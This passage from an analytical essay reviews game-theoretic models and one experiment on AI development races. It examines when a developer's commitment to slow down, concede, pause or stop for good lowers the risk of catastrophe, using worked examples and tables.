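The general results still hold when the danger is lower, but they are weaker. Gan repeats the calibration with a 25 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed. A racing developer's hurdle becomes 1.7 percent a month, which is 6.9 times the hurdle under a common rule, compared with 33 times in the original calibration. The best common rule lowers the risk to 3.8 percent, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69.

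Gan does not rerun the one-developer experiment at this level. A rough calculation with the same formulas, holding the rivals at 50 percent, suggests that a first mover adopting the common rule's pace would lower the risk from 25 percent to between 18 and 19 percent. That is about 30 percent of the reduction under the common rule, close to the result at 75 percent. The first mover would also lose less, because a head start matters much less in this version. It would keep a 27 percent chance of the prize and lose about 9 percent of its payoff.

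Fixing the safety share probably understates how useful restraint could be, because the computing power that the first mover takes out of capability research goes to customers rather than to safety. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, finds that a single regulated developer could cut its risk from 75 to 51 percent by moving computing power from customers to safety, without slowing its research. Competition would reduce such a gain. When Gan raises the safety share of all three racing developers from 5 to 25 percent, they increase capability research from 50 to 75 percent, and the risk falls to 54 percent.

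The timing is also rigid, since the first mover cannot speed up again if nobody follows, and its rivals cannot wait to see whether it keeps its word. Gan imposes the restraint without explaining what would hold the developer to it, although a developer moving at the common rule's pace would gain by speeding up.

How much one party's restraint achieves also depends on whether it is ahead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries, with the follower six months behind the front-runner. If the front-runner pauses capability research for 12 months and puts the effort into safety, the risk falls from 80 to 29 percent, almost as low as the 27 percent when both pause. These figures apply if the danger from both countries ends as soon as either completes its takeoff. If the follower remains dangerous until it completes its own takeoff, the same pause lowers the risk only from 99 to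 94 percent. The second case is the closer comparison with the three-developer model, which also counts the danger from each developer until that developer finishes.

Some slowdowns by the front-runner increase the overall risk. In Gan's model, a cap on the front-runner's monthly hazard raises the overall risk from 80 to 97 percent, because the cap slows it mainly near the end, when its models are most dangerous, and gives the follower time to catch up while knowing less about safety. The follower does not choose a response in this model, but continues at full speed along a path that Gan sets in advance.

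## When does a safety commitment hand the race to a rival?

In the models so far, a developer that slowed down still had some chance of winning. That chance can vanish if the developer with the highest score always wins and everyone knows how far apart the competitors are, as in the race modeled in *Racing to the Precipice*. A developer's score in that model is its capability minus its safety level, so a rival can overtake a front-runner that promises too much safety.

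### How much safety a lead can pay for

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, all teams choose their safety levels at the same time. The results below, which are not in their paper, follow from its payoffs if the front-runner chooses first.

Suppose two developers both know that the front-runner's capability is ahead by d. The front-runner publicly fixes its safety level at s. To overtake, the laggard must choose a safety level just below s − d. As in the original model, it prefers overtaking to staying behind if s is greater than d/e, where e is enmity.

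In the paper, the top team therefore settles at a safety level of d/e and always wins. A front-runner that commits first can also knowingly lose by promising more than d/e. Its best losing promise is full safety, because the laggard can then win with a safety level just under 1 − d. The front-runner values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, so conceding is worth (1 − e)(1 − d) to it, while keeping the lead is worth d/e.

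The table gives the results for a lead of 0.1.

| Enmity | Front-runner's choice | Winner's safety | Front-runner's payoff | Laggard's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Keep the lead | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | Concede | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | Keep the lead | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | Concede | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.90 |

With enmity of 0.5, the front-runner does better by conceding, because it would rather see its rival win with a 90 percent chance of safety than win itself with a 20 percent chance. With enmity of 0.9, it keeps the lead and runs an 89 percent risk of disaster. Conceding would lower its payoff by only about 0.02 and cut the risk of disaster to 10 percent, so even a modest concern for safety beyond its own payoff would lead it to concede.

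The front-runner prefers to concede if e(1 − e)(1 − d) is greater than d, where e is the level of enmity and d is the front-runner's lead. For a lead of 0.1, this covers every level of enmity between about 0.13 and 0.87. Below that range, neither side minds losing very much, so the front-runner can win while being fairly safe. If its lead is at least as large as e, it can be completely safe and still win. With a lead of more than 0.2, it never prefers to concede.

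### What conceding depends on

The front-runner can concede only if its promise is binding. Once the laggard has settled on a safety level just below 0.9, the front-runner could lower its own slightly, retake the lead and raise its payoff from 0.45 to almost 1. A laggard that expects this will not relax. For the same reason, no front-runner concedes when both developers choose at the same time.

Conceding also works much less well when there is a third developer. Suppose three developers are each 0.1 apart in capability and enmity is 0.5. If the front-runner commits to full safety, the other two still have to race each other, and the more capable one can stay ahead only with a safety level of 0.2. The risk of disaster remains 80 percent, and the former front-runner's payoff falls from 0.2 to 0.1.

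Sharing the prize makes it more attractive to hold the lead safely and also more attractive to concede. In Bova and colleagues' analysis of the Windfall Clause, a pledge to donate part of the winnings affects developers' choices in the same way as lower enmity, because it narrows the gap between winner and loser. Suppose all developers pledge half the prize and value donated money at 80 percent of money they keep. By the paper's formula, enmity of 0.9 then has the same effect as enmity of 0.5. With a lead of 0.1, that would make a front-runner prefer conceding to racing.

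### If the laggard commits first

The laggard can't win by committing first, since the front-runner can match whatever safety level the laggard chooses and still be ahead by d. But the laggard's commitment can change how dangerous the front-runner's victory is. If the laggard fixes its safety level at 1 − d or higher, the front-runner can choose full safety and still win.

With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, the front-runner then gets a payoff of 1 and the laggard 0.5, compared with 0.2 and 0.1 in the simultaneous race. Both payoffs are five times as high, and the risk of disaster falls from 80 percent to zero. This promise must also be binding, because otherwise the laggard could wait for the front-runner to choose full safety, then undercut it and get 0.9. A laggard with full enmity has no reason to make the promise, because it gets nothing if its rival wins, even safely.

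Each developer would still rather have the other commit. The front-runner gets 1 if the laggard holds back first and 0.45 if the front-runner concedes. The laggard gets 0.9 if the front-runner concedes and 0.5 if the laggard commits first. The winner is safest when the laggard commits, and the laggard's promise doesn't require anyone to give up a lead.

### Favourites and underdogs

Economists found a similar difference between strong and weak competitors in contests where effort improves a player's odds but never guarantees victory. *Strategic Behavior in Contests* (Dixit, 1987) found that a favourite that commits to its effort in advance chooses more effort than it would if both players chose at the same time, while an underdog that commits in advance chooses less.

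The two players respond to each other in opposite ways. If the favourite tries harder, the underdog's chances get so poor that extra effort is hardly worthwhile, so it tries less. If the underdog tries less, the favourite's position is secure, so it can try less too. Each player can therefore get the other to try less, but the favourite has to try harder to do it.

In an example with invented numbers, the prize is worth 1.5 to the favourite and 1 to the underdog. Each player's chance of winning is its share of the total effort, and effort lowers the payoff of the player who makes it.

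| Who commits first | Favourite's effort | Underdog's effort | Total effort | Favourite's payoff | Underdog's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| Favourite | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Underdog | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.17 |

Both players do best when the underdog goes first. A favourite's early commitment raises total spending in a contest, while an underdog's lowers it, according to Baik and Shogren's comment on Dixit's article, *Strategic Behavior in Contests* (2008, first published in 1992). Morgan and Várdy (2005), describing this work in *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, explain that if players can choose when to move, the underdog goes first and the favourite waits. Wolfgang Leininger independently reached the same result. According to *More on more efficient rent seeking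 and strategic behavior in contests* (1994), total spending in his model is also lower than when both players move at once.

In an AI race, "effort" corresponds to speed gained by taking fewer precautions. A purely self-interested front-runner would commit to going faster, and a laggard would commit to going slower. With several competitors, the incentives are worse for safety. Dixit shows that any player gains by overcommitting effort if none of its rivals is an odds-on favourite. This fits the earlier three-developer example, where the first mover did best by nearly doubling its speed.

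*Favorites and Underdogs* (Shogren and Baik, 1992) provides some experimental evidence for the claim about favourites. Favourites who moved first committed to more effort than in simultaneous play, and underdogs often chose their best reply. Together, players spent significantly more of the prize's value than the simultaneous equilibrium predicts. The results only partly matched the theory, and a laboratory contest for a fixed prize does not include the risk of a disaster that harms both sides.

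### Adding a shared disaster

Unlike the underdog in Dixit's contest, a laggard in an AI race has reason to fear a disaster that would harm both sides, which gives it an extra reason to match its rival's restraint.

The model of a prize P and a stake K from earlier shows when this reason is strong enough. Suppose developers differ in strength, so that one may have a better chance of winning at the same speed. The same calculation as before shows that a developer whose chance of winning is p answers a small act of restraint with restraint if

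P/K > (1 − 2p)/p².

When N developers are equal, p is 1/N and this becomes the earlier condition, N(N − 2). The right-hand side is negative for a developer with a better than even chance, so a front-runner always matches a laggard's restraint. A laggard with a 40 percent chance matches the front-runner's restraint if the prize is more than 1.25 times the stake. The prize must be more than 8 times the stake for a laggard with a 25 percent chance, and more than 80 times for one with a 10 percent chance.

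The further behind a rival is, the more likely it is to use a front-runner's restraint to catch up. A distant rival has little chance of winning and therefore little extra to lose, but its speed becomes much more useful if the front-runner slows down. This is a reason to expect a laggard's commitment to achieve more than a front-runner's, even when a disaster would ruin both.

However, the front-runner is sometimes the right one to commit first. Hoffmann and Rota Graziosi give an example in which player 1 gets twice as much competitive benefit from each unit of effort as player 2, but does far more damage to the shared prize. Player 1 holds back because of the damage, which makes it the underdog, with about a 42 percent chance of winning. Player 2, the favourite, commits first to less effort because player 1 will then reduce its own. By analogy, a front-runner's restraint is more promising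 when its rival's speed is especially dangerous and the rival knows it.

All these results assume that the rival can observe the commitment at no cost. Morgan and Várdy show that in a contest with a fixed prize, any cost of observing, however small, removes the whole benefit of committing. The follower can work out what a self-interested first mover would choose, so it has no reason to check. The first mover knows this and chooses the same effort as it would if both moved at once. The benefit survives a small observation cost if the follower can observe how effective the effort was and luck makes that hard to predict.

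This argument may be too pessimistic for AI companies, because rivals don't know exactly how much a competitor cares about safety and so have a reason to look at what it does. Morgan and Várdy cite work in which such private information can restore the value of commitment. The argument is still a reason for a developer to make its restraint easy to see, for instance by tying it to a release date that rivals already follow.

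### Pausing from behind

According to an argument that circulated on internet forums in 2026, a laggard with no hope of winning should go further by stopping altogether and showing the front-runner that it has stopped. The front-runner can then pause too and spend the time on safety. Since the laggard would lose anyway, it is better off losing to a safer AI.

For the laggard, the argument requires that:

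- it cannot catch up at current speeds, and the front-runner will not slow down enough to let it overtake;
- it would rather lose to this particular rival than see AI escape human control;
- finishing second is worth nothing, so it gives up no consolation prize by stopping.

If the laggard gains nothing by racing, even a small chance that the front-runner will pause is worth having.

The front-runner can pause safely if it would notice the laggard restarting and could restart in time to stay ahead. It also has to rule out a technical breakthrough that would let the laggard overtake it during the pause.

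This argument depends mainly on the laggard having no hope of winning, and it weakens quickly if the laggard has even a small chance. Suppose the front-runner and the laggard would produce equally safe AI, with a 60 percent chance of avoiding disaster, and enmity is 0.5. A laggard with a 5 percent chance of winning would gain by stopping only if that raised the expected chance of avoiding disaster by more than 3 percentage points. If stopping created a one-in-three chance that the front-runner would pause, and a pause cut the risk by 10 points, that would be just enough. A laggard with a 20 percent chance of winning would need an expected improvement of more than 12 points, so even a certain pause would not be enough.

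Real companies also earn money from models that are not the best, so finishing second is usually worth something. If several developers are behind, all of them have to stop for the plan to work. Trying to create the right conditions could also be dangerous, since one way for a front-runner to convince rivals they can't catch up is to race harder. By May 2026 the argument's author mostly disagreed with it, saying that AI progress may not be smooth enough for the plan and that a short pause probably wouldn't solve alignment.

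Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that a front-runner can put safety first as long as it can verify that its rival is far from deployment. But near the end of the race, the same transparency could lead a laggard to deploy an unsafe system because it sees that it is about to lose. A laggard that has promised to stop is most tempted to break its promise at that point.

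### The belief that the rival is less safe

A front-runner may refuse to concede because it thinks its rival would build a more dangerous AI. Tan calls this the "Saviour's Trap" and finds the idea in public statements by Amodei, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and xAI founder Elon Musk, who have each presented their own participation as a safeguard against someone worse.

Tan's model has two players, and the game ends when one of them deploys an AI of value V at a cost of I. The AI works safely with probability π. Otherwise there is a disaster that costs each player D. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

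- πV − (1 − π)D − I for the player that deploys;
- −(1 − π)D for the other player.

When a player compares deploying with letting its rival deploy, the cost of disaster, D, is the same in both cases and cancels out. Each player therefore wants to go first as soon as V exceeds I/π, however large D is. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. If holding back would instead mean that nobody deploys for a while, the disaster term doesn't cancel, and a larger D is a reason to wait.

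Now suppose a player believes that its own AI would be safe with probability π(self) and its rival's with the lower probability π(rival). Deploying first then has an extra benefit of

D × (π(self) − π(rival)),

which Tan calls the saviour premium. For example, let I be 14 and D be 100. If both AIs are 70 percent likely to be safe, a player wants to deploy first once V exceeds 20. If it thinks its rival's AI is only 60 percent likely to be safe, the premium is 10 and the threshold falls to about 5.7. If D is 140, the threshold is zero, and the player would deploy an AI with no economic value to stop its rival from deploying one. The more a player fears disaster, the sooner it deploys.

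The logic is sound if the two probabilities are fixed, but racing is likely to change both. In Tan's own model, safety improves with research time τ according to π = 1 − exp(−λτ), where λ is the speed at which a developer learns about safety. Suppose λ is 0.05 a month for one developer and 0.04 for its rival, and the rival would deploy after 24 months. The rival's AI would then be 62 percent likely to be safe. The better developer's AI would reach 70 percent in the same time, but only 45 percent if it deployed after 12 months. The better developer can deploy up to about five months before its rival and still be the safer choice. If it deploys any earlier, its winning makes the world less safe, even though it is right about being better at safety.

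A developer may also misjudge its rival by looking at how the rival behaves during the race. In the simultaneous version of the race by Armstrong and colleagues, with a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, the front-runner has a safety level of 0.2 and the laggard 0.1. The front-runner could truthfully claim to be twice as safe. But the laggard is at 0.1 only because it is trying to win against a front-runner at 0.2. If the front-runner committed to full safety, the laggard would win with a safety level of almost 0.9.

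The front-runner's belief in its rival's incompetence would have to be quite extreme to justify racing in this example. Suppose it thinks the rival's AI is only a fraction q as likely to be safe as the rival's precautions suggest. Conceding is then worth 0.45q to the front-runner instead of 0.45, while keeping the lead is still worth 0.2, so it should race only if q is below 0.44. If it cares only about avoiding disaster, not about who wins, it should race only if q is below 0.22.

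Two developers can each believe they are the safer one, but at least one must be wrong. Tan suggests that the belief may sometimes be accurate, because companies that invest different amounts in safety research would produce AI with different risks. But a company that sees its rival's shortcuts and knows its own good intentions is poorly placed to judge which of them is safer.

The case for staying ahead depends more on what the rival would do with extra time than on how safe it is today. A front-runner has a good case if its rival would be just as reckless without competition, or if a third company would keep pushing the rival to hurry. The second possibility is hard to dismiss, since in Gan's model the other two laboratories slowed down only a little when the third almost stopped its research. The case is much weaker if there is only one serious rival, and it wants to survive and would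 use the time to be more careful.

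## What happens when a developer can slow down and speed up again?

The developers in the earlier examples choose once and cannot change their choice. A real company can pause for six weeks and then resume, while its rivals watch and adjust. This makes its restraint less binding but also less risky, because it can speed up again if it sees a rival still racing.

Fudenberg and Koh model a race like this between two firms that care only about profit. The rules are:

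- At every moment, each firm picks a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Its capability is the total of its past progress, so it never falls.
- A safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a constant speed g, which is less than 1. Neither firm can change g.
- There is no danger while the front-runner is at or below the threshold. Once it is above, a disaster can happen at any time, and the hazard may grow with the distance. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.
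- Each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profits at a rate a, and each unit of its rival's capability lowers them at a smaller rate b. If both advance at full speed, their profits grow at a rate of a − b.

Only the front-runner's capability creates danger, so a laggard can race without adding risk as long as it stays behind. In Gan's model, by contrast, every developer adds its own hazard. A front-runner above the threshold also remains dangerous during a pause, until safety catches up with the models it already has.

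### How pacing works

Fudenberg and Koh compare a pattern in which both firms always race with one they call pacing. Under pacing, a firm that is behind races until it catches up. The front-runner advances to a chosen distance (possibly zero) above the threshold, then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. If safety catches up first, the front-runner moves forward with the threshold at speed g while the rival closes the gap. Once the firms are level and on the threshold, both advance at speed g.

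The front-runner therefore loses its lead by holding back. Its rival catches up but does not advance beyond what is safe, because going further would put its own profits at risk.

This works only if pacing is worth at least as much to the firms as racing. Suppose they are level on the threshold, the hazard above it is a constant h, and they discount future profits at a rate r. Per unit of current profit, the two patterns are worth

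- pacing: 1/(r − g(a − b));
- racing: 1/(r − (a − b) + h).

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if h ≥ (1 − g)(a − b). The right-hand side is the profit growth that both firms give up by slowing from full speed to g. If the hazard grows with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace h with the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth the same amount.

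With g = 0.5 and a − b = 0.25, the cutoff is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. If time is measured in years, profits grow at 25 percent a year when both firms race and at 12.5 percent when both pace. The firms can sustain pacing only if racing carries at least a 12 percent chance of disaster per year.

Racing can also persist until the effective hazard exceeds a second cutoff, (1 − g)a. This is the growth a front-runner gives up by slowing down while its rival keeps racing, so up to that cutoff, racing remains the best reply to a rival that always races. When both slow down, each gets part of this growth back, because its rival's capability also grows more slowly.

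The table adds invented values of a = 0.5, b = 0.25 and r = 0.3, which put the second cutoff at 0.25.

| Hazard per year | Chance of disaster in a year | Value of racing | Value of pacing | Possible in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10% | 6.67 | 5.71 | Only racing |
| 0.20 | 18% | 4.00 | 5.71 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.30 | 26% | 2.86 | 5.71 | Only pacing |

The firms race despite a 10 percent annual chance of disaster because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else.

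Faster safety progress also favours pacing. In this example, raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the two cutoffs to 0.05 and 0.10. Greater patience favours pacing too if the hazard grows with distance, because patient firms give more weight to the dangerous later stages of a race.

### When both outcomes are possible

Between the two cutoffs, both firms would rather pace, but each will race if it expects the other to race. A front-runner considering a slowdown has to guess what its rival will do after catching up.

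In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the front-runner is on the threshold with a small lead. Racing at once is worth 0.345 to it. If it slows down and its rival races on after drawing level, it gets 0.340. Their formulas also imply that it gets 0.370 if the rival holds back. Compared with racing at once, slowing down gains the front-runner about 7 percent if the rival holds back and loses it 1.5 percent if the rival races on. Slowing down is worthwhile if the front-runner sees at least a 17 percent chance that the rival will hold back.

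The loss is small partly because the front-runner can resume racing as soon as the slowdown fails, which it could not do if it had stopped for good, and partly because it gives up a lead of only 0.1 units of capability. If its lead were more than about 0.29 units, the front-runner in this example would rather race forever than let its rival catch up, even if the rival would then hold back. This gives the laggard another reason to hurry, because narrowing the gap makes the front-runner more willing to wait. Above the second cutoff, a front-runner on the threshold paces no matter how large its lead is.

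Restraint also has to start before safety falls too far behind. In the table's middle case, firms that are level with each other and already above the threshold will pause only if safety can catch up within about 15 months. If it would take longer, they keep racing, because during a long pause they would lose growth and still be exposed to the danger they have already created.

### What a firm can secure by pausing alone

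The strategies so far depend only on the firms' current positions. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that respond to everything that has happened. If the hazard is below the first cutoff and firms discount the future heavily enough, two firms that start tied at the threshold always race. At higher hazards, the risk of disaster is limited by what a firm can secure without its rival's cooperation.

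When the firms are level on the threshold, either can guarantee itself at least the value of racing. If one pauses briefly instead, its rival may pull ahead and rise above the threshold. The rival can then wait for safety to catch up and advance in step with it for a while. It won't choose anything worth less to it than this option, which limits how much danger it will accept. A disaster would end both firms' profits, so the rival's caution also protects the paused firm.

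Pausing may therefore guarantee a firm a higher payoff than racing does. If so, both firms can count on that higher payoff whenever they are level on the threshold again. This makes the rival's safe option more valuable, which raises the guaranteed payoff further. Repeating the argument gives a minimum payoff for each firm in every equilibrium. Very dangerous paths would leave the firms with less than this minimum, so they cannot be equilibria.

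The proof requires r to be greater than a and g to be greater than 0.5. The worked example narrowly fails the second condition. The guarantee may also be small, since the proof guarantees the paused firm at most a fraction (r − a)/(r + b) of what the rival expects to get. With a = 0.5, b = 0.25 and r = 0.6, that fraction is about 12 percent. A guaranteed minimum also doesn't mean pausing is a firm's best choice.

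Responding to the past can even make the race more dangerous. For some hazards between the two cutoffs, including 0.15 in the earlier example, there is an equilibrium in which the firms take turns at risky development and both earn more than they would by pacing. Each firm accepts the other's turn because it will get its own turn later.

### Hidden progress

Pacing is harder when firms cannot see each other's latest models. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag, L, between building a model and deploying it. The model earns profits, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival only when the firm deploys it.

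If a firm secretly races at full speed while its rival paces at a fraction g of that speed, the cheating firm gains on the rival at a rate of 1 − g. When the rival sees the first sign of this, after a lag L, the cheating firm leads by L(1 − g). The rival can then race too, but it never closes the gap if both go at full speed. With g = 0.5 and a lag of six months, the lead equals three months of full-speed development.

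Below the first cutoff, firms cannot sustain pacing at any lag, and above the second they can sustain it at every lag. Between the two, they can sustain it only if the lag is short enough. With the table's values, the longest lag that still sustains pacing is just under three months at a hazard of 0.13, 14 months at 0.15 and about four and a half years at 0.20. In this example, secrecy is a serious obstacle only when racing is only slightly worse than pacing.

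Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by letting an outside evaluator of AI models, such as METR, follow their research from inside. Such a firm remains free to speed up, but its rival will find out in time to respond. Fudenberg and Koh assume that internal AI models are not dangerous before deployment. If they were, transparency would matter more, because a hidden race could end in disaster before anyone noticed it.

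### When falling behind makes a rival reckless

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the laggard can race safely because it only reaches capabilities that the front-runner already has. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) instead considers a laggard that is dangerous because it understands the technology less well.

In the model, two states compete to deploy a technology that gives a decisive advantage. Each state's knowledge can rise by chance from level 1 to level 3. In every period, both states decide at the same time whether to deploy and how powerful a version to use. A more powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster, unless the state has reached level 3, where deployment is safe. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, where e is enmity, and a disaster gives both −1.

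A simplified case shows when a laggard gambles. Suppose it will certainly lose if it waits. If it deploys now, there is a probability q that the race ends immediately, either because it wins or because it causes a disaster. The probability of disaster alone is d. Deploying is better than waiting if

e × q > d.

If the laggard has a 15 percent chance of winning and a 15 percent chance of causing a disaster, it gambles when enmity is above 0.5. If it is so far behind that it has only a 1 percent chance of winning, and the risk of disaster is the same, it gambles only when enmity is above 0.94.

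The full model gives a similar result. A laggard that is far behind or only moderately hostile waits, and the race becomes more dangerous if that laggard catches up. A laggard that is hostile and close enough to have a real chance of winning gambles. Catching up makes this laggard more careful, because it can then compete with technology it understands better. The front-runner may also take more risk, in order to win before the laggard causes a disaster.

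Stafford and colleagues' results suggest that if a front-runner paused to let its rival catch up, the effect would depend on the rival, though they do not model such a pause. It could calm a hostile rival that is close behind, but it could bring a rival that had given up back into the race.

Safety progress always favours pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but here, making the most powerful version somewhat safer can raise the overall risk because states then choose to use it. In Stafford and colleagues' example with enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy that version if each attempt carries less than about a 17 percent risk of disaster. Above about 20 percent, neither deploys while one is behind, and if they draw level they use a weaker, safer version.

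### An experiment on falling behind

The experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* used the two-company race described earlier, in which a safe choice is worth 1 step and an unsafe choice 1.5. In each round, each participant also earned 1 point if both chose the safe option and 2 points if both chose the unsafe one. If they chose differently, the unsafe participant earned 2.4 points and the safe participant 0.6.

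The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, but risked a setback that would wipe out all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was proportional to the winner's share of unsafe choices. A winner who always chose unsafe development faced a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance, depending on the group.

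Of the 471 people recruited online, 340 completed the experiment. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, who chose unsafe development 58 percent of the time. The results supported neither of the main predictions registered in advance. Participants did not choose safe development more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

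The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that participants who were behind tended to choose unsafe development more often than those who were ahead, but the statistical evidence is weak. In the most detailed regression, each extra step ahead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about 26 percent, which was barely significant (p = 0.048). When the regression left out the participant's first-round choice, the effect was smaller and not significant (p = 0.113).

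The two estimates apply only when both players had chosen safe development in the previous round. Among participants who had just chosen unsafe development, the estimates are slightly in the opposite direction, with those further ahead more likely to choose it again. The effect of position is also hard to separate from that of past behaviour, because players get ahead by making unsafe choices.

The evidence that people copy their opponents is stronger, but it also depends on the method. In the most detailed regression, an opponent's unsafe choice in the previous round raised a player's odds of choosing unsafe by about 80 percent. In the regression planned in advance, which accounts for some pairs being less safe than others throughout, neither this effect nor the effect of position quite reached conventional statistical significance.

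The payoffs also gave players who were behind a reason to be unsafe. As *Humans Are More Diverse* explains, only a winner or tied winner could suffer a setback, so a participant who was sure to lose could earn more in every remaining round by choosing unsafe development, at no risk. Seven AI language models also played the game in that study, and the models differed in how they responded to being ahead or behind. Some could recite the rules but had trouble keeping track of the race.

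The human experiment does not test a binding promise to be safe, because participants chose simultaneously. It also does not test a pause, because even safe development moved a player forward at two thirds of full speed.

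## Will a rival stop once one developer has stopped for good?

A pause that a developer can end at any time gives its rival little to rely on. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study the opposite case, in which a firm can stop only once and can never restart. This is the closest any of the 2026 race models comes to a binding first move. One firm leaves the race for good, and the other decides how much further to go alone. The rules are:

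- Two firms advance at the same constant speed until they stop, so a firm's level of technology equals the time it has spent in the race.
- A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. After stopping, it keeps earning from what it has already built, but its rival's further progress erodes those earnings.
- As long as either firm continues, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard depends on the more advanced technology and never falls as that technology improves.
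- Once both firms have stopped, the danger is over.

One way to picture the danger is that disaster would occur at some unknown level of technology. Each step forward could reach that level, but levels a firm has already passed safely pose no further risk.

### Why the race has a ceiling

Suppose two firms are level and one believes the other will stay where it is. If the first firm continues for a moment, it raises its future profits by a small percentage and runs a small risk of losing them all. It should stop at the ceiling, the point where the hazard reaches the rate at which its own progress raises its profits. The ceiling is based on very optimistic beliefs, since a rival that stands still is the best a racing firm can hope for.

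If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, no equilibrium goes beyond the ceiling. Once one firm has stopped, the other faces a rival that stands still, so it stops at the ceiling or earlier.

Now suppose both firms are still racing when they reach the ceiling. Each knows that if it stops, the other will see this and, as the only firm still racing, stop too. Either firm can therefore end the race at once, with the two level. If a firm continues, it earns at most what it would earn against a rival that had stopped, and beyond the ceiling that is less than it gets by stopping. Both firms therefore stop.

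The proof works for any number of firms, because each firm that stops leaves one fewer in the race, until the last one has no reason to go on. It assumes that a firm's percentage gain from its own progress is never smaller when a rival is more advanced.

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the ceiling with a contest for market share. A firm with technology x, facing a rival with technology y, earns profits in proportion to

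exp(bx) × exp(cx)/(exp(cx) + exp(cy)).

The first factor is the value of better technology in itself, which grows at a rate b. The second is the firm's share of the market, and c measures how strongly a lead increases that share. The hazard at time t is h × exp(kt), so it starts at h and grows at a rate k. When the firms are level, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of b + c/2, which gives

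ceiling = (1/k) × log((b + c/2)/h).

With k = 0.4, b = 0.3, c = 1 and h = 0.2, the ceiling is about 3.5.

Advancing to the ceiling may still be dangerous. The chance of a disaster on the way there is 1 − exp(−(b + c/2 − h)/k), which is 78 percent with these numbers. The numbers are illustrative, but the ceiling is so high for a reason that does not depend on them. Each firm counts the market share it would gain by moving ahead of the other, although neither gains any if both advance together. If the firms could agree on a common stopping point, only b would matter, and they would stop at about 1.0. The risk would then be 22 percent, and each firm's expected payoff would be about 45 percent higher than at the ceiling.

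### When one firm stops first

There is always a leader-follower equilibrium, in which one particular firm is expected to stop first. That firm works out how its rival would respond to each possible stopping time and picks the time that is best for itself.

Fudenberg and Koh prove that when firms observe each other perfectly, every equilibrium follows one of two patterns. In one, the first mover stops before the ceiling, and its rival continues for a while, takes the lead and then stops, also before the ceiling. In the other, both firms stop together at the ceiling.

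The table gives the rival's best response to several stopping times in the example above, with a discount rate of 0.1. The figures are calculated from the model's formulas.

| First mover stops at | Rival stops at | Chance of disaster | First mover's payoff | Rival's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.47 (the ceiling) | 3.47 | 78% | 3.64 | 3.64 |
| 2.50 | 3.03 | 69% | 3.05 | 4.86 |
| 1.01 | 2.34 | 54% | 1.88 | 7.05 |
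| 0 | 1.91 | 44% | 1.04 | 8.46 |

The rival also stops, and it stops earlier if the first mover does, because it soon has most of the market and further progress would add little to its share. But the rival always goes further than the first mover, which greatly reduces the first mover's payoff. If the first mover stops at 1.01, the risk of disaster falls by 24 percentage points, but the first mover loses almost half its payoff while the rival's nearly doubles. A firm that cares only about profit would therefore not stop until it reached the ceiling.

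Stopping early can be profitable if even a small lead wins most of the market. In Fudenberg and Koh's calculations, the two developers stop at different times once c is above about 1.8. With c = 2.5, the ceiling is 5.1, and racing to it carries a 97 percent chance of disaster. The first mover does best by stopping at about 3.9. Its rival continues to about 4.2, which is enough to win 69 percent of the market, and then has little reason to go on.

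The first mover's payoff is about 8 percent higher than if both had gone to the ceiling, and its rival's is about 60 percent higher. As in the earlier race between two equal developers, each would prefer the other to move first. The risk of disaster is still 89 percent, so a stop that benefits the first mover can come much too late for everyone else.

### When news of the stop arrives late

The ceiling depends on the rival seeing the stop at once. In practice, the rival may need time to find out whether a company has ended its research or just gone quiet. Fudenberg and Koh model this by having news of a stop arrive at random at a rate w, so the average delay is 1/w. The news proves that the firm has stopped but doesn't reveal when.

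They isolate the effect of the delay by using a simpler race with a constant hazard. Each unit of a firm's own technology raises its profits at a rate a, and each unit of its rival's lowers them at a rate m. The hazard h is higher than a, so the ceiling is at zero, and each firm wants to stop at once if it knows the other has stopped.

Their example uses a discount rate of r = 0.1, h = 1, a = 0.5 and m = 0.25. This discount rate is lower than the paper's own assumptions allow, since they require r to exceed a − m, but the values below are still finite because the hazard is high. Per unit of current profit, a firm's options are worth:

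- **racing forever**, if the rival does the same: 1/(r + h − a + m) = 1.18;
- **stopping together**: 1/r = 10;
- **stopping while the rival races forever**: 1/(r + h + m) = 0.74;
- **stopping first**, if the rival will stop when it hears: 0.74 + 9.26 × w/(w + 1.35).

The value of stopping first depends on how quickly the rival finds out, because until then the firm that stopped falls behind and is still exposed to a disaster. Stopping first is worth little more than stopping alone if the rival finds out very slowly, but almost as much as stopping together if it finds out very quickly.

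If w is below

r × a/(h − a + m) = 1/15,

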